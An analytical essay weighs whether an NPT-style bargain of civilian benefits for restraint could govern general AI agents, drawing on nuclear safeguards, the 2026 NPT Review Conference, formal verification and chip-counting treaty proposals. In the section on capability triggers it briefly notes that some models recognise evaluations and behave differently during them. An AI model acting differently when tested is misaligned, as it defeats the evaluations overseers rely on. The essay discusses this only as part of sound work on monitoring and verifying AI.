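Superpower cooperation underlies several of these explanations. Washington and Moscow put their shared interest in nonproliferation above their rivalry, as Emmanuelle Maitre recalls in the European Leadership Network's *The NPT after New York* (2026), and together they could protect allies and threaten everyone else. On this view, smaller states accepted restraint partly because neither superpower would help them escape it.

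Robichaud suspects that the norm against acquiring the bomb mattered most. Most members of the Nonproliferation Treaty see little military or political use for one. Regional agreements also helped them trust each other. The Treaty of Tlatelolco, which opened for signature in 1967, eventually covered all 33 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean. A government that joined could show its neighbours that it was not seeking a bomb, and so avoid an arms race that none of them wanted.

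A government with no interest in nuclear weapons gives up little by agreeing not to build them, so a modest amount of civilian help may be enough to get its signature. The same offer is less likely to work on a government that badly wants the weapon. Pakistan's former prime minister Zulfikar Ali Bhutto said that his people would "eat grass or leaves" to get the bomb, which Pakistan later built. The history gives little reason to think that reactors could have changed his mind. General AI agents attract far more governments than nuclear weapons did, because they are useful in ordinary work, so a larger share of governments would probably be reluctant to accept restraint.

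### Cases that test the bargain

Studying individual countries gives a closer view than totals do, because one can sometimes see what a government received and what it did next.

India never joined the treaty, and when it exploded a nuclear device in 1974, it called the explosion peaceful. A rule based on a state's declared purpose could not have dealt with this, because the same device would also work as a weapon. Exporting countries responded by narrowing the list of things that anyone could buy without inspections, rather than offering India and other outsiders better civilian terms in return for a promise.

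Supporters of the bargain rely most on the example of Ukraine. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had Soviet nuclear weapons on their territory and gave them up. Stafford and Trager partly credit civilian nuclear help for Ukraine's decision. Robichaud says all three countries received "economic and security assistance". Both accounts can be true if the economic assistance included nuclear help, but in Robichaud's account security assistance was an essential part of the exchange.

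Ukraine also shows a weakness in that kind of trade. It handed over the weapons once, but its security depended on what other governments did for decades afterwards. Russia has since invaded, made nuclear threats and seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, as the European Union's representative complained at the 2026 Review Conference. A state offered a continuing benefit for permanently giving up a capability would have reason to remember this. Ukraine is an unusual precedent, though, because it surrendered weapons that another country had built, while most states covered by an AI agreement would be promising not to build something.

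North Korea is the clearest example of a government that joined the treaty without wanting the restraint it was meant to secure. In the 1990s the IAEA discovered that North Korea had secretly extracted plutonium while a member. Romania had done so too, and Iraq turned out to have a covert weapons programme. Under a basic safeguards agreement, a country declares which materials and sites inspectors may check, so a government could remain a member in good standing while working on a bomb elsewhere. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, a stricter agreement that gives inspectors wider access and is in force in 140 states. North Korea now has the bomb and says it left the treaty more than two decades ago.

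**Iran** is the hardest of these cases for the proposed AI bargain, because its dispute with other governments is about the civilian technology itself. Robichaud writes that because the treaty doesn't bar its members from enriching uranium, a country can keep all its obligations and still come within "a screw's turn" of a weapon. He adds that Iran, whose secret weapons programme was discovered, might already have succeeded if it had been more patient.

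Iran says it enriched uranium almost to weapons grade for civilian purposes only. The United States says no civilian purpose requires enrichment that high. The IAEA's governing board has found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, and inspectors have asked about undeclared nuclear material at several undeclared sites. American aircraft bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the United States and Israel began a second campaign on 28 February 2026. Iran has not let inspectors into the sites bombed in June 2025, according to *UN Conference to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement*, an Indian Express article based on an Associated Press report.

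The treaty left governments room to dispute Iran's intentions because it protected enrichment, which a weapons programme needs, as well as the production of electricity. Verified AI would avoid this problem only if states accepted finished systems without insisting on the means to produce them.

### The 2026 Review Conference

Parties to the NPT meet every five years to review how it is working. The eleventh review conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without an agreed final document, as did the conferences of 2015 and 2022. The parties last agreed on one in 2010. Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, notes that the review process had never before failed three times in a row.

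The president of the conference, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, tried to prevent this by circulating a short draft early. Most states praised its paragraphs on wider access to peaceful uses of nuclear energy, according to the Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* (2026). But Iran objected to being singled out for failing its safeguards obligations, and the United States objected to a sentence expressing concern about attacks on Iranian nuclear facilities.

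Viet's next draft kept a paragraph on Iran's safeguards, removed the reference to attacks on its facilities and urged all states not to attack peaceful nuclear sites. The Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week* quoted both passages and reported that Iran still would not accept the mention of its programme and disliked losing the sentence about the attacks. By the last day Viet had cut other disputed passages, including those on North Korea and on the safety principles for Zaporizhzhia. He had also reduced the text on Iran to a single paragraph, still in brackets to show that it was not agreed. The paragraph ended with "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons".

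That statement does little more than apply Article II to one country by name. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports, citing anonymous diplomats, that the American delegation insisted on keeping language that faulted Iran, while Iran rejected it and wanted the condemnation of the attacks restored. Viet decided not to put the document to the conference, so neither side had to block it in public. The United States then proposed adopting the part about improving future reviews as a separate decision. Russia, China and Iran opposed this, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026), and the conference dropped it.

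Observers disagree about how far the conflict over Iran explains the document's failure. Chatham House calls it the primary cause, but also thinks something else might have blocked the document if Iran had not. Elbahtimy reports that many of the treaty's traditional supporters were indifferent to the final draft because Viet had weakened so much of it. Cudey thinks the deeper problem is that governments have stopped treating their obligations as parts of one exchange. One complaint is that states without the bomb face steady pressure while the nuclear-weapon states modernise their arsenals. Egypt, which Stafford and Trager cite as a state that civilian help persuaded, belongs to the coalition that criticised the nuclear-weapon states after the conference for being inflexible on disarmament.

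The treaty's legal obligations remained after the failure, as Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament affairs, stressed (United Nations, *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*, 2026). Maitre points out that a large majority of states without nuclear weapons were ready to accept a final text that neglected many of their priorities, which suggests that they still value the treaty. Elbahtimy is less reassured. He calls it "self-soothing" to argue that final documents do not matter, because a treaty's strength depends on governments continuing to invest in it. Attendance gives his view some support, since only four countries sent a minister to deliver their opening statement, far fewer than at earlier conferences.

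States also disagreed about what the civilian half of the bargain should contain. Maitre reports that Russia sided with Iran on access to enrichment technology and on export controls. The American delegation presented Project ASCENT, an initiative to promote uses of nuclear technology other than generating power. Both governments supported peaceful uses, but the American offer covered applications that a state can use without being able to make fissile material. Iran wanted to keep its access to enrichment, which produces that material, and Russia was willing to defend that access.

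An offer of verified AI would run into the same disagreement. Countries that received only certified controllers could complain that the suppliers were keeping the important technology, the general models behind the controllers, for themselves. They could also point to the war. Iran and some other states emphasised at the conference that two nuclear-armed states had attacked safeguarded facilities. A government deciding whether to open its data centres to foreign inspectors will want to know whether inspection would protect them or give attackers a list of targets.

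Six months later, the disagreements persisted in all three parts of the treaty, including peaceful uses, according to *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026), written for the UN's disarmament research institute. The next review conference will be in 2031.

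## Whether safe AI can be separated from dangerous AI

Iran and the United States disagree about which nuclear technology counts as peaceful. American officials had to answer the same question in 1946, after President Harry Truman asked for a plan to put nuclear energy under international control. Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson chaired the committee, and a board of consultants under David Lilienthal wrote the plan, with the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer as its main author. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946) became the basis of the Baruch Plan. It lists which nuclear activities are safe to share and which are not, and a bargain over verified AI would need similar lists.

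### Safe and dangerous activities in 1946

The consultants thought that if countries ran reactors that made plutonium and merely promised not to put it in bombs, inspection alone could not give reasonable security against cheating. They proposed instead that an international authority own everything dangerous, from uranium mines onwards. If anyone else then opened a mine, that alone would be a warning, whatever purpose they claimed for it.

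The consultants did not want the authority to own all nuclear work, because they expected people to resent such a complete monopoly and turn against the plan. They therefore had to define which activities were dangerous. An activity was dangerous if it helped to obtain the raw material, to produce enough plutonium or uranium-235 of the right quality, or to make a weapon from it. A plant that could do one of these things after minor changes was dangerous too. An activity was safe if, with a little supervision, it was "physically incapable of contributing to the making of atomic weapons", whatever its operators intended.

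Radioactive tracers for medicine and research were clearly safe because they involve tiny amounts of material. Small research reactors were too, because they would take far too long to make a bomb's worth of plutonium. The consultants called power reactors "more marginal", but they wanted private companies and national governments to be able to build them and thought denaturing would make this possible.

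Denaturing means mixing the bomb material with another isotope of the same element. Uranium-238 dilutes uranium-235, and heavier forms of plutonium, such as plutonium-240, spoil plutonium-239. The mixture would still work as reactor fuel, but a country could not remove the unwanted isotope by ordinary chemistry, because isotopes of an element react in the same way. The consultants estimated that a government that seized the fuel of one such power reactor would need two or three years to make a small number of bombs.

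The consultants acknowledged that the safe reactors would need fuel that only dangerous plants could make, and that dangerous reactors would have to generate about one kilowatt for every kilowatt from the safe ones. The international authority would therefore own about half of a large nuclear power industry. The consultants also warned that the line between safe and dangerous "will not stay fixed", and that an agency unable to redraw it would not deserve confidence.

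### Why denaturing failed

The first correction came within two weeks, on 9 April 1946, when the State Department (1946) released a statement by twelve people from the wartime bomb project, including Oppenheimer. They wrote that a control system based only on denaturing would not be safe enough. A country would need one to three years to build isotope separation plants and process enough material for a significant number of bombs, but only some months if it already had the plants. The delay therefore depended on whether the country had an enrichment plant, which nobody could learn by examining its fuel.

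Denaturing plutonium offered much less protection than that. Plutonium-240 gives off stray neutrons, which can start the chain reaction too early and weaken the explosion. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan* (2021), a set of lecture notes from Nuclear Policy 101, recounts that some of the scientists already suspected in 1946 that better weapon designs would overcome this, and that American tests in the late 1940s showed they could. In 1962 the United States exploded a device made with reactor-grade plutonium, the kind that forms in power reactors, but kept the result secret until 1977, according to the Department of Energy's *Additional Information Concerning Underground Nuclear Weapon Test of Reactor-Grade Plutonium*. The department's *Reactor-Grade and Weapons-Grade Plutonium in Nuclear Explosives* (1997) concludes that virtually any mixture of plutonium isotopes can make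 a weapon, although some are less convenient.

The idea survived in a different form for uranium. Low-enriched uranium is in effect denatured, and governments settled on 20 per cent uranium-235 as the point at which uranium becomes directly usable in weapons. IAEA inspectors plan their work around this threshold, treating 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as enough that they cannot rule out a bomb if the uranium is enriched above it, and 75 kilograms if the uranium is below it.

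The line works because a laboratory can measure enrichment, and because nearly all power reactors run on fuel below 5 per cent, so most customers have no reason to go near the limit. That second condition is weakening, because several designs for small reactors would use fuel enriched to between 10 and 20 per cent, known as HALEU. Kemp, Lyman and colleagues argued in *The weapons potential of high-assay low-enriched uranium* (2024) that the practical limit for weapons lies below 20 per cent, and they wanted the United States to restrict reactor fuel to 10 or 12 per cent. The American Nuclear Society, a professional body, replied that making a bomb from such fuel would be highly complex and, for some fuel types, impossible.

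In January 2025 the head of the US nuclear security agency announced plans to have the National Academies study the question. She said the type of reactor and the quantity and form of the fuel were important factors alongside enrichment, according to IPFM's *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025). The best-known line in nuclear control is still a convention after half a century of use, and experts still disagree about where to draw it.

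### Four things a supplier can hand over

A nuclear supplier can sell electricity, lease fuel, build a reactor or teach a customer to enrich uranium. The choice affects how much the customer gains and how much closer it gets to building a bomb. An AI supplier has a similar choice.

| What the supplier hands over | Nuclear example | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| The output | Electricity sent across a border | A weather forecast, a design for a drug, a share of profits |
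| Supervised use | Leased fuel that the supplier takes back when it is spent | Access to a model on the supplier's computers |
| The artefact | A reactor | The weights of a model |
| The know-how | Enrichment technology | Methods for training general models |

Imported electricity powers homes and factories and gives the buyer nothing to use in a weapon. Some benefits of AI, such as weather forecasts and money, are just as harmless. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) includes transfers of AI profits or tax revenue among the main ways to share the benefits. Money gives away no capability, but the recipient acquires no skill with the technology and depends on a foreign government to keep paying. Other AI outputs are riskier than electricity because they can be instructions or working programs, some of which are dangerous. A supplier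 that provides only outputs still has to limit what customers may ask for.

Under a fuel lease, the supplier owns the fuel and takes back the spent fuel with the plutonium still inside. The AI equivalent is to let customers send requests to a model that stays on the supplier's machines. This provides a far larger share of AI's benefits than leased fuel does of nuclear technology's, because customers can use a general model for almost any task the supplier permits. The supplier can refuse a request or close an account. Some capability still leaks, since harmful requests may get past the supplier's checks and a customer may train its own model on the answers. The arrangement also gives the supplier power over its customers, and Dennis and colleagues list coercion among the problems of sharing AI benefits.

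A reactor gives its owner electricity for decades, along with engineers who understand nuclear technology and a growing stock of spent fuel that contains plutonium. Sharing an AI model's weights can also transfer dangerous capabilities, to a degree that depends on the model. The weights of a general model contain all its abilities, and whoever holds them can remove its developers' safeguards. A small network trained only to balance an electricity grid has few other abilities that someone could misuse.

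The hard case lies between these two, and Dalrymple's method may produce it, because it starts from a powerful general model and trains it for one job. If the finished controller is still a large network, it may retain abilities that the job does not use. A certificate that it balances the grid safely would not reveal those abilities, because the certificate covers only the controller as installed. A recipient could extract the weights and retrain them. A supplier would need to prove that its networks behave well in their job and also keep them too small to have many other abilities.

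Uranium enrichment technology frees a country from foreign fuel suppliers but also brings it close to a bomb. AI training methods can likewise make a country both more independent and more dangerous. Dennis and colleagues treat "technological self-determination" as a separate motive from economic growth, because many countries depend on foreign AI systems that they have little power to shape. Computing power, data, skilled people and training methods would do most to increase these countries' self-determination, but would also help them most if they decided to build an unverified general agent.

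Knowing how to check an AI system is different from knowing how to train one. ARIA's tools for modelling and proof would let a government examine a system without learning how to make a powerful one. But sharing safety knowledge can also reveal secrets. Hatz describes a 2024 study by Ding of American cooperation with Russia and China on nuclear safety. The more complex the technology, the more each side risked exposing sensitive information, and the more trust the exchange required.

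Premise 1 is therefore plausible for some outputs and for small artefacts. It is weaker for supervised access to a general model, where safety depends on the supplier's checks, and false for the weights of a general model. The states that most want independence would be asking for the items that are hardest to make safe.

### The missing weapons-grade threshold

Hatz and Prasad doubt that a grand bargain can work for AI because the technology has no obvious equivalent of weapons-grade uranium. A government that wants to offer safe AI and forbid dangerous AI must be able to tell them apart, and experts cannot yet reliably verify that an advanced system is safe.

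Horowitz and Kahn (2025) argue in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* that AI differs from nuclear technology in both its uses and its strategic value. Nuclear power supplies less than 10 per cent of the world's energy, and the technology's most important use in international politics is as a weapon. AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity or the combustion engine, and they expect most of its uses to be commercial, or military but not weapons, such as planning and maintenance. AI's strategic value also rises gradually as models improve, whereas having even one old nuclear bomb changes a country's position in the world.

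Governments drew a line for uranium enrichment even though the same plant can serve both civilian and military purposes, so dual use alone does not rule out a line for AI. Customer demand is a more serious difficulty. Most countries with reactors were content with fuel enriched well below 20 per cent. In AI, the abilities that make an agent dangerous, such as planning over long periods and working without supervision, also make it more useful in ordinary work, so customers would constantly push for any limit to be loosened. The dispute over HALEU is a small version of this, because new reactor designs gave people a commercial reason to approach the 20 per cent limit.

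Horowitz and Kahn accept that superintelligence might one day have an all-or-nothing effect by giving its creator a lasting lead, though they call this ambiguous and unproven. Much of their disagreement with supporters of restraint is about whether AI's dangers grow gradually. If they do, and AI's uses grow with them, a ban at any particular level looks like an arbitrary limit that gives up substantial benefits. If some range of capability could end in disaster for everyone, staying well short of it matters more than exactly where the line is.

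Scher and colleagues take the second view, and their draft treaty limits the scale of AI training and bans certain kinds of research. The limit on scale is the closest equivalent to an enrichment percentage in any of the proposals because it is a number. But it restricts the computing power used to train a model, and developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount. A limit that is cautious one year could be too generous a few years later, so somebody would have to keep lowering it.

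The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946 could base nuclear controls on uranium because physicists knew it was essential to producing atomic energy. The report noted that the problem would be "vastly more difficult" if people could extract atomic energy from clay or iron. There is no theory yet that inspectors could use to identify which property of a neural network corresponds to danger.

### Using a proof as the line

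Supporters of verified AI can reply that the line could be based on evidence that a system is safe, rather than on its use or power. A system would be permitted if it came with a certificate that an independent program accepts, which is a yes-or-no test. The same rule would apply to a hospital, a power company and an army, which weakens the general-purpose objection.

The rule is only as good as the specification, however. A developer could prove that an agent never sends a message longer than 1,000 characters, but the agent could still do great harm in short messages. Governments would therefore have to agree, job by job, on which specifications count and which mathematical models of the world are good enough. Ammann, the current director of ARIA's programme, expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which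 people will have to audit carefully.

Ammann also raises a difficulty for treaties. A foreign government needs a reason to believe that the operator is running the system that a certificate describes, but the owner may not want to reveal how the system works. Cryptographers can prove a statement without disclosing the secrets behind it, but Ammann writes that adapting their methods to this problem needs more research.

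Requiring a proof would also exclude many programs that are probably harmless, such as spelling checkers, because very few of today's programs come with one. The proposal therefore forbids only unverified systems that are also general. But a proof cannot settle how many domains are too many, and a travel assistant like the one O'Keefe describes is already fairly general.

### What formal verification can do in 2026

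A formal proof establishes a statement of this kind:

every behaviour of the system, in model M, satisfies specification S

A system can cause harm even if its proof is flawless. Something may happen in the real world that M leaves out, or S may omit something people care about. The installed system may also differ from the one in the proof. Testing at least exposes the system to the real world, so a careful buyer would want tests as well as a proof.

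AI has sped up the search for proofs, which used to be the slowest step. Ammann's reading list for the programme includes a November 2025 paper in *Nature* by Hubert and colleagues on formal mathematical reasoning at the level of the mathematics Olympiad, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model from April 2025 that breaks a theorem into smaller goals. These results are less informative about power grids or hospitals, because a mathematics problem is already defined and involves no physical world that a model might misdescribe.

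AI has also increased the amount of work that needs checking. In tests that the research group Epoch AI published in April 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line set of biology programs on its own. Epoch estimated that this would have taken human engineers 2 to 17 weeks. Ammann begins her thesis with the gap between how fast AI agents write software and how fast anyone can verify that it is correct. In a March 2026 paper, Lahiri calls turning what people intend into an exact specification a "grand challenge".

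Physical systems are further behind. ARIA's researchers are still designing a common language that can describe smooth physical change, chance, software and neural networks together. The programme is due to end in late 2027. Ammann lists energy, transport and medical devices among the fields the programme hopes to enter after cybersecurity, as the tools mature. She warns that finding an ordinary proof of stability for a neural network that controls a power grid "may not be tractable".

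### A grid controller and a general agent

A much simplified grid shows what a proof would cover. Suppose that the grid should run at 50 hertz. When demand exceeds supply the frequency falls, and when supply exceeds demand it rises. Let x be the distance from 50 hertz, s an unexpected surplus or shortage of power in megawatts, and k the number of megawatts by which the controller adjusts supply for every hertz of error. Then

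rate of change of x = (s − k × x) / H

where H is a constant that reflects the inertia of the spinning generators. Assume that the surplus or shortage is never larger than some limit, L.

If x rises above L/k, then k × x is larger than s, so the right-hand side is negative and the frequency falls. If x drops below −L/k, the frequency rises for the same reason. A grid that starts within L/k of 50 hertz therefore stays there. If L is 1,000 megawatts and k is 5,000 megawatts per hertz, the frequency stays within 0.2 hertz of 50 hertz.

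Mathematicians would present this using x², which shrinks whenever the frequency is outside the band. Such a quantity is called a Lyapunov function, and it works as a certificate. Finding one for a complicated system can be very hard, but checking that it shrinks when it should is much easier. Where a neural network replaces the simple rule k × x, researchers can train a second network to serve as the Lyapunov function. Ammann considers these "neural certificates" a promising way around the difficulty with ordinary proofs. An April 2026 paper by Capucci and Myers, also on her list, covers combining Lyapunov functions for the parts of a system.

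Suppose a storm cuts off 3,000 megawatts of supply. The proof remains correct, but it covers only shortages of up to 1,000 megawatts. If the controller can call on 3,000 megawatts of reserves, the frequency settles 0.6 hertz too low. If it has only 1,000, the frequency keeps falling until something else intervenes. The proof is also no help if an attacker sends the controller false readings, because it relies on the readings being right. The monitor and backup controller in ARIA's design would limit the damage, but the backup's guarantee also depends on assumptions.

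A general agent in charge of the same grid might do better in that storm. It could read the forecast a day ahead, ask power stations to postpone maintenance, pay factories to use less electricity and write new control software during the emergency. It would also notice possibilities that nobody had put in a model. But nobody could prove such open-ended behaviour safe. A country that had the agent could also give it other jobs, such as attacking another country's grid or developing better agents, whereas the controller can only run a grid.

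A recipient could get some of a general agent's advantages without needing the agent itself. The supplier could use the agent to design the controller, model a wider range of storms and search for the proof, then send the recipient only the certified result. After a bad storm, the supplier could use the agent again to produce a better version, although the recipient would wait longer for help than a country that had its own agent.

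The supplier would still have a general agent, though. The 1946 consultants accepted a similar problem with reactors when they wrote that "safe operations are possible only because dangerous ones are being carried out concurrently". They wanted an international authority to carry out the dangerous operations, but the NPT left enrichment to individual countries under safeguards. An AI bargain in which suppliers use agents to make verified systems would have to choose one of those arrangements, or allow suppliers general agents that it forbids to everyone else.

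### Capability triggers instead of proofs

Governments could also look for an AI equivalent of the weapons-grade threshold by testing what models can do. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, published a primer on this approach, which it calls if-then commitments. A developer or government promises to have certain protections in place if a model shows a specific dangerous capability. The trigger might be a model giving real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. The protections might include much tighter security for the model's weights, or a halt until that security exists.

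In Hatz and Prasad's version of the bargain, development continues unless an evaluation sets off a trigger agreed beforehand. They prefer this to restrictions on hardware, which they fear would deepen the divide between rival countries. Countries would keep the broad benefits of general AI below the triggers, so they would give up less than under a rule that demands proof of safety. Hatz and Prasad also hope that common triggers would make promises about safety more credible and give more countries a part in writing the standards.

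The triggers share the weaknesses of all testing. Some models can recognise a test and may behave differently during it, whereas uranium does not change when an inspector is present. Testers can also find a dangerous capability only after somebody has trained a model that has it, and by then a thief or a later government could use the weights. An enrichment limit, by contrast, can stop a country before it has any bomb material.

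If-then commitments therefore require a weaker form of restraint. States would promise to react to a dangerous capability rather than promise never to build general agents. The two approaches could be combined by testing ordinary models and requiring a certificate for any use of a model that sets off a trigger. Spelling checkers and travel assistants would then not need a proof, but the system would still depend on detecting the trigger in time.

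### How much of the benefit a bounded system could supply

Under Dalrymple's threshold, verified AI must provide more than 5 per cent of the value of unconstrained AI. Nobody has measured what share it could provide, and that share probably differs greatly between kinds of work.

Software is the most promising field. A program is defined exactly, so a proof about it needs fewer assumptions about the outside world, and people can use a verified program without the agent that wrote it. Ammann's examples include operating systems, cryptographic libraries and computer chip designs. The benefit is smaller for programs whose purpose is hard to state exactly. An engineer can define precisely what it means for a cryptographic library not to reveal a key, but not what it means for a game to be enjoyable.

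Infrastructure offers a large but limited gain. Ammann is looking for applications worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year when fully in use. Much larger gains depend on abilities that a bounded system lacks. Dennis and colleagues report that some economists expect AI to raise growth only modestly, while others think governments should prepare for very fast growth from widespread automation. The faster forecasts depend on AI replacing human labour cheaply across many occupations. Most jobs include tasks that nobody has written down, so a system limited to a specified task could take over at most part of each job.

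Scientific and policy advice falls somewhere between. A verified planning tool could recommend a vaccination schedule with a guarantee that holds within its model, and officials would decide whether to follow it. For subjects such as climate and epidemics, where scientists are unsure what causes what, Ammann expects researchers to check that a model is consistent instead of proving it correct. That would be useful, but a consistent model of an epidemic can still predict the wrong number of cases.

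The value of the offer would also vary between countries, and would be lowest for those leading in general AI. Many poorer countries have more basic needs, since people without a computer or reliable internet cannot benefit much from any AI. Dennis and colleagues recommend paying for digital infrastructure now because it is useful and low in risk. This help needs no proof of safety, and it might persuade some governments more readily than a verified controller would.

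Verified systems would also have to compete with general ones that people already use. Dennis and colleagues noted in 2025 that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta's Llama 3.1 were available in most countries. States considering the NPT, by contrast, could not get a free reactor elsewhere. A hospital that already has access to a general assistant will want a verified tool only where the assistant's mistakes would be unacceptable, such as in setting the dose on an insulin pump. There, a bounded system could be worth more than a general one.

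## Whether AI has a scarce material that inspectors could count

Premise 2 holds that outsiders can check whether a state is keeping its promise. Certificates do not settle this, so inspectors would have to find out whether anyone is training a general agent in an undeclared data centre. Nuclear inspectors can often detect cheating because every bomb needs fissile material, which they can weigh. For AI, inspectors would need something else they can count that dangerous systems cannot do without.

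### Weighing plutonium

Once a state has declared its nuclear material to the IAEA, plant operators keep accounts for each area of a site. Whenever an operator takes stock, inspectors can compare the accounts with what is there:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

When nuclear material comes as separate items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, the amount found should match the amount on record, and any difference needs investigating. When a plant handles powders or liquids, some difference is expected because no measurement is exact, according to the IAEA's 2022 glossary of safeguards terms.

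Suppose a reprocessing plant starts the year with 50 kilograms of plutonium, receives 1,000 kilograms in spent fuel and ships out 980. According to its records, 70 kilograms should remain, but the stocktaking finds 62. The glossary gives an expected uncertainty of 1 per cent for this kind of plant, or about 10 kilograms, so ordinary error could easily explain the missing 8. The agency also tries to keep false alarms to 5 per cent or less, which means ignoring any gap below about 16 kilograms. A state that took 8 kilograms would set off the alarm only about one time in five. It would have to take about 29 kilograms before inspectors had a 90 per cent chance of noticing.

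More frequent stocktaking reduces the error, because less material passes through the plant between counts. Uranium enrichment plants are also easier to check, with an expected uncertainty of 0.2 per cent.

The IAEA's "significant quantity" is the amount of nuclear material at which the agency can no longer rule out that a bomb could be made. It is 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. These amounts allow for losses during manufacture, so they differ from the critical mass, the least material that can sustain a chain reaction. The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into metal bomb parts, and sets targets for how soon inspectors should detect missing material. The targets below come from the IAEA's 2001 glossary and apply to states where the agency has not ruled out secret nuclear work.

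| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Target for detecting a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from a compound | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from a compound | One month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

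The times assume that the state has already built the necessary plants and tested every other part of the bomb. Such a state would need 7 to 10 days to shape plutonium metal, which is less than the one-month target for that material.

The amounts are also partly a matter of choice. George Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. If the IAEA adopted the lower figure, it would need to inspect about twice as often. Moore considers the agency chronically underfunded, which makes any change a political dispute among its members.

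Between visits, the agency relies on equipment such as cameras and seals. In 2025 it maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, verified more than 24,000 seals and carried out nearly 3,000 field inspections, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Seals and cameras help detect tricks that accounts alone would not reveal, such as replacing fuel assemblies with dummies or temporarily borrowing material from another plant for an inspection.

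### What the agency learned from Iraq

Material accounts cover only what a state declares, so Iraq could hide its weapons programme. The agency's yearly inspections of declared sites almost entirely missed it, and inspectors uncovered it only after the 1991 Gulf War, according to the Congressional Research Service (2017). *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* recounts that Iraq did some of the work in buildings next to the ones under inspection.

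The IAEA began a programme to strengthen its inspections at the end of 1993. Existing agreements allowed it to use satellite images, collect environmental samples and ask earlier for the designs of new plants. Other changes needed each state's consent, and in May 1997 the agency's board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which states may choose to sign.

A state that accepts the protocol reports on its whole fuel cycle, from uranium mines to nuclear waste. It also reports fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material and its manufacture and export of sensitive equipment. Inspectors may resolve a question by visiting places the state never declared as nuclear sites, and, as the IAEA's *Strengthening measures* describes, they may take environmental samples there. Sampling works because enrichment and reprocessing leave traces that a laboratory can identify long afterwards.

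If these checks turn up nothing suspicious, the agency can conclude that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. It cannot conclude this for a state without the protocol. According to IAEA figures, about a quarter of the states with safeguards agreements still lacked the protocol in June 2025.

Inspectors checking an AI agreement would need to keep a register of what states declare and search for what they hide. The search would be harder than in nuclear inspections in one respect. A training run leaves no telltale residue on a chip, as plutonium work leaves dust, so inspectors would have to catch the run while it was happening or find records of it.

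### The case for counting chips

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive and come from very few companies. Nvidia designs the vast majority of them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and most AI chips depend on a manufacturing process that perhaps two or three of its plants can run. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the finest circuits, using extreme ultraviolet light. Two or three companies dominate the fast memory that AI chips need. Scher and colleagues, whose draft treaty relies on these facts, argue that a supply chain this narrow would be fairly easy to monitor and hard to copy in secret.

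Inspectors could also recognise AI chips, which currently differ from the processors in telephones because they have large amounts of fast memory and circuits built for multiplying tables of numbers. Large groups of these chips use so much electricity and need such large buildings that intelligence agencies can probably find them. Scher and colleagues think that data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to locate and that those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. For smaller sites they would rely on domestic police powers, sales records, interviews with the technicians who build data centres, and whistleblowers.

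There is a serious case for counting chips, which are in some ways easier to track than uranium, since uranium is mined in many countries. But a chip is more like a centrifuge than like plutonium. Eight kilograms of plutonium are worrying wherever they are, whereas the same chips can run an existing model for customers in the morning and train a new one in the afternoon. Inspectors would have to find the chips and then learn how they were being used.

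### How the MIRI draft would register and cap chips

The MIRI draft has the most detailed rules for counting. It measures AI training in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. It measures chips in "H100-equivalents", after a widely used Nvidia chip that can perform about 989 trillion such steps a second at a standard level of precision.

| Activity | Threshold | Rule |
|---|---|---|
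| Training a new model | Up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| Training a new model | 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Approval and monitoring |
| Training a new model | Above 10^24 operations | Banned |
| Training an existing model further | Above 10^23 operations | Banned |
| Owning a group of chips | Above 16 H100-equivalents | Only in a declared, monitored site |

Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each country would move every group of chips above the 16-chip limit into declared sites and register the chips' location, type, number, serial numbers and connections. It would update the register at least every 90 days. Owners would give 14 days' notice before moving chips and wait for approval from a new international inspectorate, the Coalition Technical Body. Broken chips would count as working ones until inspectors certified their destruction. Large data centres could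 stay in place and in private hands, but owners of smaller groups might have to move their chips into a shared site and use them remotely.

The rules also try to stop people from splitting a large group of chips into smaller groups. Chips count as one group if they share a building, have connections faster than 25 gigabits a second, or work together on one task. A country could not rotate chips between sites to avoid monitoring, which would be like borrowing plutonium for an inspection.

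For a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, the developer would hand over the code and give supervised access to the data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only techniques from an approved list. The inspectorate could grant exceptions, for uses such as self-driving vehicles or medical technology, that allow larger runs under supervision.

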